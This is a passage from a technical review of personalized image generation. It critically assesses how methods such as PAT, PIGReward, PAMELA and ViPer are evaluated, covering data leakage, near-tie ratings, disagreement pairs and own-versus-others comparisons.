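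PrefBench understates some of these difficulties. Its pictures combine attributes with prompts that other people wrote, so a simulated user has no favourite subject that keeps appearing with a favourite style. PrefDisc chose correctly between two pictures 98.7% of the time on PrefBench, but only 53.1% of the time for real Pick-a-Pic users, where guessing gives 50%. The model behind the ViPer score was correct 81.6% and 52.7% of the time, respectively. Ten human experts who tried to infer the real users' preferences from the same kind of evidence were correct 57.6% of the time, so those histories were hard for people to interpret too. The scores in both sets of ablations can therefore show whether a method follows a simulated user's list of attributes, but they are weak evidence of whether a real person would like the result.

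### What identifying a user proves

Dang and colleagues also tested whether PPD's embeddings could identify users, but with real users. They took 300 people from Pick-a-Pic, made embeddings from four of a person's choices at a time, and trained a classifier to identify the person. The correct person was among the classifier's top 16 guesses 90% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing.

Four choices alone could not produce this result if everyone had answered the same four questions. Four either-or answers sort people into at most 16 groups. For each group, the classifier can return 16 users, so its guesses can cover at most $16 \times 16 = 256$ of the 300 users. If each user appears equally often in the test, the highest possible accuracy is 256/300, or 85%, and reaching it requires everyone to answer with perfect consistency. If people pick the image they prefer only 75% of the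 time, the probability that a user gives any particular set of four answers is at most $0.75^4$, or about 32%, and the highest possible accuracy falls to 27%.

However, the users had typed their own prompts and judged the resulting images, so they had not all answered the same questions. PPD's vision-language model receives those prompts and images along with the choices, so the prompts and images must have carried part of the signal. For example, a user who keeps asking for dragons is easy to recognize regardless of which images they prefer.

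Repeated prompts and images may also have helped the classifier. Dang and colleagues chose the 300 people with the most recorded pairs, and consecutive records in Pick-a-Pic often share a prompt and an image. If one group of four choices was in the training data and a neighbouring group was in the test data, the classifier could recognize the session instead of the person.

The result does rule out the possibility that the embeddings were nearly identical for everyone, which would have left the generator with nothing to personalize with. The choices may also have contributed, since showing that prompts and images carry part of the signal doesn't show that they carry all of it. But a classifier can identify someone by their subjects without any information about how they like those subjects to look.

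Subjects may have mattered a good deal here. In *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation*, Lee, Heo and Lee (2025) say that Pick-a-Pic lacks distinct variation between users because its designers wanted to capture general preferences. Their own dataset, PIGBench, has 75 records of people ranking sets of four images. The sets come from a common pool of 100 short prompts, so repeating the identification test on such data would remove the most obvious clue, each person's favourite subjects.

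As a simpler check on the existing data, researchers could keep each person's prompts and images, randomly swap which image in each pair counts as preferred, and retrain the classifier. If it still placed the right person in its top 16 guesses 90% of the time, the choices would have added nothing. If accuracy fell sharply, the embedding would contain some information about preferences. Neither Dang and colleagues nor Mo and colleagues report such a test.

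### Varying an incidental feature on purpose

A direct experiment would give a person's liked pictures an incidental feature in common and measure whether the personalized generator repeats it. No published experiment seems to have tested this for visual taste.

The closest test of whether a generator copies incidental features is a small demonstration by Mo and colleagues. They built histories in which the liked and disliked pictures showed different breeds of dog, then asked PrefGen for "a photo of a dog". In one set of histories, they evened out the backgrounds and colours so that these could not reveal the preferred breed. PrefGen's example outputs show dogs of the liked breed, which suggests that it can pick up more than colour. But the experiment removed coincidental cues instead of adding one, so it can't show whether PrefGen would have copied the background if every liked dog had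 stood on a beach. It also tested a preference for a breed, which is closer to a subject than to a taste.

Researchers working with text have come closer. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which the safer of two written answers always wins, but the answers also contain different numbers of small blue diamonds. The diamonds have nothing to do with safety, so the researchers know a model should ignore them. *PrefPalette* (2025) uses language models to write versions of a text that differ in the level of one attribute, because attributes tend to occur together in ordinary writing. An image generator could produce similar sets, such as the same cabin with and without fog, although it is harder to change one visual feature without changing others.

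Research on copying subjects and styles shows that image generators pick up unwanted features. *Selectively Informative Description can Reduce Undesired Embedding Entanglements in Text-to-Image Personalization* (2024) lists five kinds of mistake that occur when a model learns a subject from a few photographs, including copying the background, nearby objects and the subject's pose. Copying the pose is particularly likely when there is only one photograph, but it can also happen when several photographs show similar poses. The paper proposes describing the unwanted features in the training captions, so that the model links them to those words instead of to the subject. The same idea might help Premier. If the captions of a user's liked pictures mentioned the water, the embedding might be less likely to store it.

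*Only-Style* (2025) tries to keep content from leaking out of a reference picture that should supply only a style. It locates the parts of the picture that show the subject and limits what the generator takes from them. People generally preferred its images to those of other methods. But the user of such a tool has already specified that only the style matters. A system that learns taste from liked pictures has to infer which features matter, and FABRIC's near-copies of liked images show what can happen when it doesn't.

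Researchers could test for this fairly easily with a simulated user who likes warm pictures and is indifferent to water. They would give the generator one history in which every liked picture contains water and no disliked picture does, and another in which water is equally common in liked and disliked pictures. They would then count how often water appears in images generated from prompts that don't mention it. Any increase with the first history would measure how much the method had learned from the coincidence, and the warmth of the images would show whether it had also learned the taste. Researchers can't set a real person's taste, but they can decide which pictures that person sees. They could show someone only warm pictures with water and cool pictures without it, build an embedding from the choices, and then ask the same person to choose between a warm desert and a cool sea.

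## Predicting choices that real people recorded

Researchers can also test a method without recruiting new participants, by using choices that people have already made. They hide some of one person's choices, fit a personal reward model to the rest, and measure what percentage of the hidden choices the model predicts correctly. Random guessing would get 50% right. Unlike simulated users, real people can contradict themselves and care about things that no list of attributes includes.

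A model can score well without learning someone's taste. *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction* (2026) explains that, in a related task, a model can rank one user's items fairly well just by placing popular items above unpopular ones. The score therefore needs a comparison, usually with a model that has a single set of weights for everybody. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* adds a second comparison, in which a randomly chosen other user's weights predict the hidden choices. If those weights do as well as the person's own, fitting weights to each person hasn't improved the predictions.

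Accuracy can also depend on whether the test uses known users, whose data helped train the shared parts of the model, or new users. In *PAL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pairs of text summaries and set preferences by a simple rule, with most users preferring the longer summary and a minority preferring the shorter one. An earlier personalized method predicted 91% of known users' choices but only 55% of new users'. PAL, which describes each new user as a blend of learned prototypes, predicted 92% of new users' choices after seeing ten from each.

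Overlap between training and test data can also inflate a score. Chen and colleagues found that 58% of the tie-free test pairs in the second version of Pick-a-Pic overlap with the first version's training and validation data. A model trained on the first version, such as PickScore, may therefore have had many of the test answers in its training data.

### How PAT gets from choices to weights

PAT, the method by Bai and colleagues that fits a linear taste model to each user, works in six stages:

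1. A large vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, looks at 50,000 Pick-a-Pic images and marks each of about 512 visual attributes as present or absent. The images come from users with few recorded choices.
2. An autoencoder compresses each list of 512 marks into 50 numbers. It consists of one network that produces the 50 numbers and another that tries to reconstruct the original marks from them. After training, only the first is needed.
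3. A small network, the evaluator, learns to compute 50 scores directly from an image and its prompt. It works on vectors from SigLIP, a frozen model that represents images and texts.
4. For each user, the system fits 50 weights to the recorded choices under the Bradley–Terry model. The weights are the sum of a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation, with a penalty on large deviations.
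5. The system then fixes the weights and adjusts the evaluator to predict all the users' choices better. It alternates between this stage and the previous one.
6. To make a picture, the system adjusts the starting noise of a frozen generator so that the user's personal reward rises.

The evaluator is necessary because the last stage has to calculate how a small change in the picture would alter its score, and the present-or-absent marks can't be used for that calculation.

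Each of the evaluator's scores mixes a visual attribute with general appeal, so a high weight on the "warmth" dimension would not simply mean that the user likes warmth. Training pushes every score to be higher for the image a person preferred. On the third of pairs that differ most along a dimension, it also pushes that dimension's score to be higher for the image with more of the attribute. If a dimension roughly follows warmth and someone preferred the cooler picture in one of these pairs, the two aims conflict. The attribute then counts about three times as much, because its aim is averaged over a third as many pairs. On the remaining pairs, training reflects only what people tend to prefer.

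Even with clearly defined dimensions, a model can predict a person's choices well with inaccurate weights. In PAT's test with synthetic users, one user had a weight of 0.11 on an aesthetic score and 0.22 on PickScore. After 100 choices, the fitted weights averaged 0 and 0.44, yet the model predicted about 89% of that user's other choices. The scores overlap, so different mixtures can lead to nearly the same choices.

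### Results for 631 users

Bai and colleagues tested PAT on the 631 people with the most recorded pairs in the training portion of Pick-a-Pic's first version. They hid 50 choices from each person and trained on the rest, repeating the split three times. With 50 dimensions, the average results were:

| Version | Hidden choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Full PAT | 77.1% |
| Deviations not fitted jointly with the shared part | 76.7% |
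| Evaluator not adjusted to users' choices | 74.7% |
| Both of these changes | 74.0% |
| One set of weights for everyone | 69.5% |
| One set of weights, evaluator not adjusted | 65.9% |

Using personal weights instead of shared ones therefore improved prediction by 7.6 points. Adjusting the evaluator added about 2.5 points to the personal version and 3.7 to the shared one.

The researchers also grouped the users by how many choices were available for training. There were 66 users with 11 to 20 choices, 55 with 21 to 30, 120 with 31 to 60, and 390 with more. Personal weights beat shared weights by 5.5 to 7.9 points across the four groups, so even 11 to 20 choices seem to have been useful. However, every user in the test had at least 61 recorded choices, including the hidden ones, and had helped to train the evaluator. We therefore can't tell from this result how PAT would do for a new user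 who makes only 15 choices.

Fitting the shared part and the deviations together should help most when a user has made few choices. It improved accuracy by 1.1 points for users with 21 to 30 choices and by 0.7 points for those with 31 to 60, but made no difference for users with the fewest choices. The comparison version also uses shrinkage, since it fits a population average first and then pulls each user's weights towards it. The experiment therefore compares two ways of using the population's choices and can't show whether shrinkage itself helps. The groups with few choices are also small enough that a difference of about a point could be chance.

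Other design choices had modest effects. Accuracy was 75.3% with 20 dimensions instead of 50, and 100 dimensions did no better than 50. Principal component analysis, a standard linear compression method, reached 76.6% with 50 dimensions, half a point below the autoencoder. The strength of the penalty mattered more. Accuracy peaked at about 77.3% and fell to 74.7% when the penalty was much stronger, because a penalty that strong holds users too close to the average.

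### Neighbouring choices can give away the answer

The gain from personal weights may partly come from consecutive Pick-a-Pic choices that share an image. Suppose picture A beats B, then C, then D. If the first and last choices are in the training data, the fitted weights will favour A's features. They will probably predict that A beats C, even if they would not help predict choices for a different prompt.

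Bai and colleagues don't report keeping all the choices from one prompt together when they divided the data into training and hidden choices. If they split the choices at random, a user with 100 training choices and 50 hidden ones would have made about 89% of the hidden choices directly before or after a training choice. Many of these adjacent choices would share a picture, though not all, since users also changed prompts.

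This could make personalization look more effective than it is. Fifty weights fitted to one person can adapt to a few pictures that keep winning, which 50 weights shared by 631 people mostly can't do. Fitting the weights only to a user's earlier prompts and then predicting their choices on later ones would better test whether the model had learned something that carries over to new prompts. It would also be closer to what an image generator has to do, which is apply a user's taste to pictures they haven't asked for yet.

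Personal weights could also reflect differences between generators. Someone who used the application while it was comparing a weak generator with a strong one might appear to prefer the strong generator's style.

### From predicting choices to making pictures

A reward model can predict choices between existing images and still be a poor guide for making new ones, as the robot experiments by Tien and colleagues showed. Bai and colleagues therefore used PAT with Stable Diffusion 3.5 to generate ten images for each of the 631 users. GPT-5.5 used a written profile of the user's taste to compare each image with one the same generator made without personalization.

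| Method | Win rate against the unpersonalized generator |
|---|---|
| PAT | 63.0% |
| PPD, rebuilt on Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 58.5% |
| Written profile added to the prompt | 55.7% |

PAT's images don't seem to have won because they were better in general. On four standard scores for image quality and match to the prompt, they beat the unpersonalized images 45% to 52% of the time. Dang and colleagues didn't have this useful check when they tested PPD on real users. But PAT's images could still have a general advantage, since GPT-5.5 may favour something that none of the four scores measures. A further check would be to show the judge images that PAT made for someone else. If those also won 63% of the time, the personal weights would not be responsible.

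The judge's instructions also mix taste with subject. GPT-5.5 is told to list the topics a user is drawn to and to consider both topics and style when it compares images. If a user who often asked for dragons now asks only for a kitchen, a small dragon on a kitchen shelf could help an image win.

PAT's 4.5-point lead over PPD doesn't show that fitting weights is better than interpreting choices with a vision-language model. PPD received four randomly chosen pairs from each user's history, while PAT used every training choice, which meant more than 60 for most users. The judge also didn't compare the two methods' images directly. It compared each method's images with the unpersonalized generator's, and the lead is the difference between the two win rates.

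PAT is also slow to generate an image, because each of its 30 adjustments to the starting noise requires a complete 30-step generation. A simple alternative would be to generate 30 pictures from random noise and keep the one with the highest personal reward. Bai and colleagues don't report that comparison, so it's unclear how much the more complicated search contributes.

PIPE, by Ryu and colleagues, learns about users in a very similar way to PAT. It describes a person's reward as a weighted combination of several base user types and finds the weights by logistic regression on pairwise choices. PAT's weights apply to visual dimensions instead of user types, but both methods reduce a person to a short list of weights without using a vision-language model to interpret each person's history. The two methods have different authors, and Bai and colleagues don't cite PIPE.

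The methods differ more in how they generate images. PIPE turns the weights into a user embedding, feeds it to the generator through an added module, and trains with Diffusion-DPO. It needs training in advance, but doesn't have to search through starting noise for each picture. Ryu and colleagues report win rates of 66.2% against Stable Diffusion XL and 63.2% against PPD. These figures can't be used to rank PIPE against PAT, because the unpersonalized generators were different.

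### Reasons instead of weights

A fixed list of dimensions may miss what a particular person cares about. Lee and colleagues try to avoid this with PIGReward, which chooses the criteria for each user. It consists of two differently trained copies of Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model.

For each recorded choice, the first copy explains why the person might have preferred that image. To train it, the researchers had it write explanations favoring both the preferred and the rejected image in every pair of a general preference dataset, then used DPO to make those favoring the preferred image more likely. The second copy reads the explanations for one user and looks at two new images. It names criteria that seem relevant to that user, scores both images on each one, adds up the scores and picks a winner. The researchers trained it on about 4,000 examples written by GPT-4o, keeping an example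 only if it reached the right answer, used at least three criteria and added up the scores correctly.

Neither kind of training tests whether an explanation gives the person's real reason. If someone chose an image of a foggy lake for its muted colours, an explanation based on the water would still favour the right one. Readers can notice such a mistake more easily with PIGReward's written criteria than with PAT's unnamed dimensions, but the written criteria don't prevent it.

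Lee and colleagues built PIGBench, their dataset of 75 user records, from short prompts that leave much unspecified. GPT-4o expanded each prompt into four versions with different styles and content, and Stable Diffusion XL made an image from each version, giving a set of four images per prompt. The researchers then removed poor images and sets that seemed unlikely to divide opinion. Each participant ranked the images in 5 to 15 of the remaining sets.

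PIGReward was tested on PIGBench and three other datasets. The comparison models included vision-language models given the same examples of each user's choices, along with population reward models and other judges given none.

| Dataset | Examples per user | PIGReward | Best other model with examples | Best model without examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 8 | 63.8% | 61.5% | 59.9% |
| PIP | 5 | 77.8% | 76.2% | 51.7% |
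| PASTA | 4 | 75.4% | 68.8% | 69.9% |
| PIGBench | 5–15 | 84.9% | 64.2% | 67.9% |

On Pick-a-Pic, PIGReward scored only about two points higher than an ordinary Qwen2-VL-7B that received the same examples. Its lead was much larger on PIGBench, where the images in a set differ in obvious ways and the researchers had selected sets likely to divide opinion. The images also differ in content, so a participant may have ranked one higher for what it shows rather than how it looks. PIGBench is also small. Most of its reported accuracies are exact multiples of 1/106, which suggests about 106 test pairs. With that many pairs, an accuracy of 84.9% has a margin of error of about seven points, which is much smaller than PIGReward's lead.

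The results on PIP are harder to interpret. That dataset contains no rejected images, so a test has to pair each image with an added one. If the added image had a different subject, a model could identify the user's image from examples of what that user usually asks for. That would fit the large gap between models with examples and models without them.

Some of the population rewards' results also look wrong. In a second version of the results, which handles ties differently, PickScore is correct on only 17% of PIGBench pairs and HPS on less than 7% of Pick-a-Pic pairs. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so the scoring rule may have counted pairs with nearly equal scores as errors. The comparison with vision-language models that were given the same examples is more informative.

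PIGReward's accuracy rose steadily as Lee and colleagues increased the number of examples from one to eight. This suggests that the method could learn more from a person's record if it were given more than eight choices.

### Many people judging the same pictures

Pick-a-Pic users mostly judged images from their own prompts, so the dataset rarely records how two people feel about the same image. Maerten and colleagues designed the PAMELA dataset to record this. Around 15 people rated each of its 5,077 images, for a total of about 70,000 ratings. The roughly 200 participants rated 365 images each on average. The images come from two recent generators, Flux 2 and Nano Banana, which leave fewer visible flaws than the generators behind Pick-a-Pic. The set consists of 1,977 art images and 3,100 photographic ones, and the prompts vary style and content separately.

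The researchers trained a model to predict how a given person would rate an image. Its inputs are the image, the prompt, a description of the image's content and style, the person's demographic details, and a user embedding. For known users, training adjusts the embedding directly. The training data also include two older datasets of people's ratings, one of artworks and one of photographs.

A new user has no trained embedding, so the system builds one from the embeddings of similar known users. First it represents the new user by an average of the images they have rated:

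$$p_u = \frac{\sum_i r_{ui}\,v_i}{\sum_i r_{ui}}$$

Here $v_i$ is a vector that represents image $i$, and $r_{ui}$ is the user's rating of it. The system calculates the same kind of profile for every known user and finds the five whose profiles point in the most similar directions. It then averages their embeddings:

$$\hat e_u = \sum_{n=1}^{5} w_n\,e_{u_n}, \qquad w_n \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\cos(\hat p_u,\,p_{u_n})}{\tau}\right)$$

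The weights $w_n$ add up to one, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the closest match dominates. The researchers used $\tau = 0.1$, which gives a known user about 1.6 times as much weight as another whose cosine similarity is 0.05 lower. The method uses the new user's ratings only to find similar people. It fits no weights, so it can't overfit in the way a 50-weight model can.

However, even a low rating pulls the profile towards an image, only less strongly than a high one. If a new user rates ten portraits at 30 out of 100 and five landscapes at 60, each group contributes 300 points, so the profile is half portraits even though the user clearly prefers landscapes. A user who gave every image the same rating would get a profile that shows only which images the system presented.

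### What 15 ratings added

Maerten and colleagues tested the model on 27 new users, with 15 ratings from each. For every pair of images a user had rated, they checked whether the model gave a higher score to the one the user had rated higher. It did so 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for version 3 of HPS, the best population reward.

Part of that two-point lead may come from training data rather than individual taste. HPS was used as released, whereas the PAMELA model had learned from 50,222 ratings of the same kinds of images by other participants in the same study. But the two models were almost equally accurate at predicting average ratings (68.0% and 67.7%), so the larger lead on individual ratings suggests some benefit from knowing about the user. That benefit could come from demographic details as well as from the 15 ratings.

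An ablation casts doubt on how much the ratings contribute. Maerten and colleagues trained a version without user embeddings and averaged the results over PAMELA and the two older datasets. Removing the embedding lowered accuracy from 73.1% to 71.2% for known users, who had rated hundreds of images, but raised it from 70.6% to 71.9% for new users, whose embeddings were built from 15 ratings. They suggest that a model without embeddings relies more on demographic details, which carry over better to new people.

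The results for different numbers of ratings are also uneven. Using five similar users each time, accuracy on PAMELA was:

| Ratings from the new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5 | 63.7% |
| 10 | 63.8% |
| 15 | 66.3% |
| 20 | 65.1% |
| 25 | 65.1% |

With five or ten ratings, the model was slightly less accurate than HPS. More ratings should make it easier to find similar users, so the drop in accuracy after 15 ratings probably reflects chance or a weakness in the profiles. The headline figure is also the best result from a search over several settings on the test users, so it probably overstates how well the method would do with another group. The 65.1% accuracy with 20 or 25 ratings may be a better estimate, and it is less than one percentage point above HPS.

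### Near-ties

A rating scale turns almost every pair of images into a recorded preference. If someone rates one image 61 and another 60, a model must usually predict that the person prefers the first to be scored as correct, even though the person might reverse the order if asked again.

Suppose a person's repeated ratings of the same image have a standard deviation of eight points. If the person's true ratings of two images differ by two points, the recorded order will match the true order only about 57% of the time. Even a model that predicted the true ratings exactly would get the recorded order wrong the other 43% of the time. If the true difference is 25 points, the orders will match almost 99% of the time.

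Maerten and colleagues measured this effect by leaving out pairs whose ratings differed by less than a chosen margin. The model's accuracy rose to nearly 80% as they increased the margin to the distance between neighbouring labels on the scale, such as "fair" and "good". Overall accuracy was therefore low in large part because it included pairs between which the person had little preference.

Leaving out near-ties reduces noise in the test but doesn't make it a better measure of personal taste. When someone rates two images very differently, it is often because almost anyone would prefer the same one. HPS also improved when near-ties were left out, and the PAMELA model's lead over it grew only slightly. A model could therefore reach 80% accuracy on clear preferences by learning mostly the tastes people share.

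### Pairs on which people disagree

A stricter test uses pairs of images on which people made opposite choices. Suppose Ana prefers the first image and Ben prefers the second. A population reward gives each image one score, so it can predict only one of their choices correctly. To predict both, a model has to make different predictions for Ana and Ben.

Accuracy over all pairs can hide whether a model predicts individual taste. If everyone agreed on 70 of 100 pairs and opinion were evenly divided on the other 30, a population reward that perfectly captured the majority view would score 85%, getting all 70 agreed pairs right and half of the rest. A model that also predicted 55% of individual choices on the divided pairs would score 86.5%. Personalization would add only 1.5 points, which slightly better training on general preferences could easily match.

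Maerten and colleagues selected pairs with conflicting preferences from their test data. On these pairs, the model correctly predicted 61.4% of about 71,700 choices by known users and 55.2% of about 13,000 choices by new users. The result for new users is less certain than the number of choices suggests, because they came from only 27 people and each rating appears in many pairs.

Maerten and colleagues take 50% as the accuracy of guessing, and say that models of average preference do no better on these pairs. That is true only if the test counts both sides of each disagreement equally. If ten people prefer A, five prefer B, and the test counts all 15 choices, a model that always picks A scores 67%. HPS's accuracy on the same pairs would have settled the question, but they don't report it.

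The result for known users is fairly good evidence that the model learned individual differences from hundreds of ratings. For new users, the model beat guessing by only five points, and age or other demographic details could account for some or all of that lead. Running the version without user embeddings on the same pairs would show whether the 15 ratings helped.

People may disagree about a PAMELA pair because of what the images show rather than how they look, since the two can come from different prompts. Ana may have preferred a plant-filled room to a plate of food because she likes plants. To test whether a model has learned how someone wants pictures to look, researchers would need pairs that people disagree about even though both images show the same subject.

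### Why 77% and 66% are not comparable

PAT's 77.1% and PAMELA's 66.3% both describe how often a model predicted which of two images a real person preferred. But the tests differ in almost every other respect:

| | PAT | PAMELA |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 631 known users | 27 new users |
| Evidence about each person | At least 11 choices, usually more than 60 | 15 ratings |
| Images in a pair | Made from the same prompt | Any two images the person rated |
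| Image generators | Older, with more visible flaws | Recent, with fewer flaws |
| If neither image was better | The user could declare a tie | A tiny difference in ratings counted as a preference |
| Accuracy without personalization | 69.5% | 64.3% |
| Accuracy with personalization | 77.1% | 66.3% |

Most of these differences made PAT's task easier. Its users had supplied more evidence and had helped train the shared evaluator. An image with a distorted hand is easy to rule out whatever the user's taste, and neighbouring choices may have revealed some of the answers.

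Results from the same source of data vary almost as widely. Mo and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model to predict preferences from eight examples per person and tested it on 70 users from the second version of Pick-a-Pic. The model predicted 61.7% of choices, compared with 57.7% for a version of PickScore trained on the same data. PIGReward reached 63.8% on Pick-a-Pic, also with eight examples. PAT's simplest version, with shared weights and no adjustment to the test users' choices, reached 65.9%. Since that version isn't personalized, its higher score probably means that PAT's test pairs were easier to predict.

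The gain over an impersonal model is more informative than accuracy alone, but the gains reported for PAT and PAMELA measure different things. PAT's 7.6-point gain comes from using personal instead of shared weights within one system, for people with long records. PAMELA's two-point gain is over an older model built by other researchers. The closest match to PAT's comparison is PAMELA's ablation for known users, where the user embedding added 1.9 points. That is about a quarter of PAT's gain, even though these users had typically rated hundreds of images.

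## Studies in which people judged images made for them

A generator that searches for pictures with a high personal reward finds both pictures the user likes and pictures the reward model overrates. Suppose the model's score for a picture is the user's true liking plus a random error, and each has a standard deviation of one point. This model would correctly predict 75% of the user's choices between random pairs, about the same share as PAT did for real users. The highest-scoring of 100 generated pictures will score about 3.5 points above average. The user will like it only about 1.8 points more than an average picture, and the rest of its score is error.

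The search still helps in this example because the errors are random. If a model consistently overrates vivid colours, a search will keep making pictures more vivid after the user has stopped liking the change. Salehi and colleagues saw an extreme case when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to increase the CLIP similarity between its images and a written description of one simulated user's taste. The images became less varied as training continued, and in the worst cases the generator produced the same high-scoring pictures whatever the prompt.

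The best way to find out whether a search has helped is to show the results to the person they are meant for, but researchers often can't. *Personalized Image Generation for Recommendations Beyond Catalogs* (2025) uses an existing dataset of ratings from people who could not be asked about new images, so it trains a second model to predict what each person would like. In *Personalized Image Generation with Reasoning and Reflection* (2026), one annotator looked at the histories of 50 users and judged the new method's image the better fit for 35 of them. The paper notes that these are not the users' own preferences. The 20 annotators in *Visual Personalization Turing Test* rated how well images suited invented people. Someone judging for another person can tell whether an image resembles that person's record, but may repeat the generator's mistakes, as a machine judge can.

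### The own-versus-others test

When users judge images made for them, a method can beat an unpersonalized generator just by improving pictures for everyone, for example by adding detail to short prompts. The own-versus-others test controls for this by also showing each user images the same method made for other people from the same prompt.

Suppose Ana prefers images made for her to plain ones 70% of the time. If she also prefers images made for Ben to plain ones 70% of the time, the method has made better images but hasn't fitted them to her taste. If she prefers Ben's images to plain ones only 50% of the time, her preference for her own images comes from their being fitted to her taste.

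When people compare images made for them with images made for others, the result depends on who the others are. If Ana and Ben have similar tastes, a good method will look weak because it should give them similar pictures. If their tastes are opposite, Ana may prefer her own image only because Ben's puts her off. Someone who hates horror, for example, will reject a horror fan's image even if their own is no better than an unpersonalized one. It therefore helps to include unpersonalized images in the comparison too.

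### How ViPer turns comments into guidance

Salehi and colleagues used this control in 2024 to test ViPer, a method that asks people to explain their reactions to pictures. Its generator, Stable Diffusion XL, is now much weaker than the best models, but few later studies have tested as directly whether images suit the person they were made for.

A new user comments on pictures chosen from a set of about 50 in varied styles, or supplies their own. Participants in the main study commented on 8 to 20 images, at any length they liked. A vision-language model turns the comments into lists of liked and disliked visual attributes. One participant's likes included "Minimalist", "Muted Colors" and "Open Spaces", and the dislikes included "Baroque" and "Busy Composition". The researchers instructed the model to ignore subject matter. If someone praises the colours without naming them, the model identifies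 them from the picture.

The lists affect the generator in two places, without any change to its weights. ViPer first adjusts the vectors that represent the prompt:

$$\mathbf{p} = E(p) + \beta\,\big(E(V_+) - E(V_-)\big)$$

Here $E$ is the generator's text encoder, $p$ is the prompt, and $V_+$ and $V_-$ are the liked and disliked lists. This moves the prompt towards what the user likes and away from what they dislike. The number $\beta$ sets the strength.

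ViPer then changes classifier-free guidance at every denoising step:

$$\epsilon_V = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, E(V_+)) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, E(V_-))$$

$$\bar\epsilon = (1-g)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t) + g\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\mathbf{p}) + \beta\,\epsilon_V\big]$$

The first line is the difference between the network's noise predictions from the liked and disliked lists. The second line is ordinary guidance with that difference added. The guidance scale $g$ equals $1+w$ in the notation used earlier for classifier-free guidance. Each step needs four noise predictions instead of the usual two.

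At $\beta = 0$, the user gets the ordinary image. Salehi and colleagues found that values up to 1 kept images faithful to the prompt, and they suggest giving users a slider. Higher values also make a user's images more alike. The prompt can override the lists. For example, a user who disliked Cubism still got a Cubist city when the prompt asked for one.

Unlike FABRIC, ViPer can't copy shapes from a liked picture, because only words reach the generator. But Stable Diffusion's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, so it may drop part of a long list of words.

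### What 20 people preferred

In the main study, twenty people each ranked eight images for each of 12 to 15 prompts. ViPer had made one of the eight for the person ranking them. In one test, the other seven came from Stable Diffusion XL without personalization. In another, they were images ViPer had made for seven other users.

| Position of the user's own image | Against unpersonalized images | Against images made for others | Random ranking |
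|---|---|---|---|
| First | 86.1% | 65.4% | 12.5% |
| In the top two | 93.2% | 82.2% | 25.0% |
| In the top three | 98.6% | 96.6% | 37.5% |
| In the top four | 99.0% | 99.0% | 50.0% |

The 12.5% benchmark is too low for the test against unpersonalized images. Seven unpersonalized images from one prompt tend to look alike, so the user is partly choosing between two looks. Someone who chose between the two looks at random would put the personalized image first half the time.

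A fairer measure is the share of the seven other images that the user's own image outranked, which would be 50% by chance in both tests. Calculated from the reported positions, that share was about 96% against unpersonalized images and 92% against images made for other people. The share was slightly lower against other people's images, so ViPer's images seem to have had some general appeal, but most of their advantage was personal.

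This is strong evidence that ViPer's images suited the people they were made for, but the test may have been easier than ordinary use. Salehi and colleagues say they tried to limit the overlap between users' tastes, which makes the other images easier to reject. The participants had also described their tastes beforehand. A person who has just complained about vibrant colours can recognize the one muted picture among eight, and may feel they should choose it to be consistent.

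The study doesn't show how few comments are enough, because Salehi and colleagues don't break down its results by number of comments. Their evidence that eight can suffice comes from a demonstration with one user. Images based on eight of this user's comments nearly matched the user's taste, but the user still consistently preferred images based on all of them.

The evidence that comments work better than likes and dislikes is also thin. The published ranking of ViPer against FABRIC and other methods comes from one user, who consistently put ViPer first. FABRIC kept producing realistic, vibrant pictures for this user, whose listed dislikes included "Realism" and "Vibrant Colors".

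### ViPer's automatic score

Salehi and colleagues also released the model that computes the automatic ViPer score, the main measure in Premier's ablations. They trained it on 5,000 sets of image pairs, some from real Pick-a-Pic users and some made for simulated users, to estimate the probability that a user would like a new picture.

The model's results were similar to those of the 20 participants on the same tests. It ranked the image made for the user above unpersonalized images 86.7% of the time, compared with 86.1% for the users themselves. Against images made for other people, it ranked the user's image first 71.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for the users. The model's score therefore somewhat overstated how personal the images were.

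The model and the users could also have reached similar totals while disagreeing about many sets of images. With rates of 71.6% and 65.4%, both could have put the user's own image first in as few as 37% of cases. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because people also judge images on things other than taste. One participant rejected a personalized picture because the person in it looked starved.

The score may also be biased towards ViPer when researchers use it to compare methods, because ViPer made some of the images labelled as liked in the scoring model's training data. To reduce this bias, Salehi and colleagues added images that Stable Diffusion XL made from rewritten prompts. But those images also displayed attributes from a simulated user's list, so the score may still favour any method that makes listed attributes obvious. That would help explain why Mo and colleagues found that the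 model predicted simulated users' choices much better than real users' choices.

The score also needs more examples than many of the methods it evaluates. In a test on 100 simulated users, its accuracy was near chance with very few example images and levelled off at about 91% after roughly 18. Researchers can't rely on it when each participant has supplied only eight images.

Finally, the score is not a safe target for training, since image quality fell when Salehi and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to raise it. If a method was trained on this score or used it to select images, a high score is no longer good evidence that people would like the results.

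### Steering with the PAMELA predictor

Maerten and colleagues also used PAMELA, their rating predictor, to guide a search for better prompts. A language model writes 20 variations of the user's prompt, and the generator FLUX.2-dev makes an image from each. The predictor scores the images for one user. The language model then receives the best prompt and its score, and writes 20 more variations. It gets no other information about the user. The search runs for at most five rounds, or 100 images, and stops early if the score doesn't rise for two rounds in a row.

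For comparison, the researchers ran the same search with two models that don't take the user into account: version 3 of HPS, and Q-Align, which rates the quality and appeal of images. Both led to an oversaturated, generic look, and Q-Align's images were also less realistic and left out parts of the prompt. The PAMELA predictor mostly changed lighting, camera angle and viewpoint.

It sometimes changed the setting too. One prompt described raw concrete walls with fiddle-leaf figs. For one user, two searches both added a "mystical forest", and for another, both added a city street. The instructions told the language model to keep the original content but didn't forbid additions. A user may like the result because they like forests, which is not a preference about how an image looks.

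The repeated results show that the search wasn't picking up arbitrary variations. Maerten and colleagues also take them as evidence that the predictor steers reliably towards each user's taste, but two searches could still reach the same result if the predictor were consistently wrong about a user.

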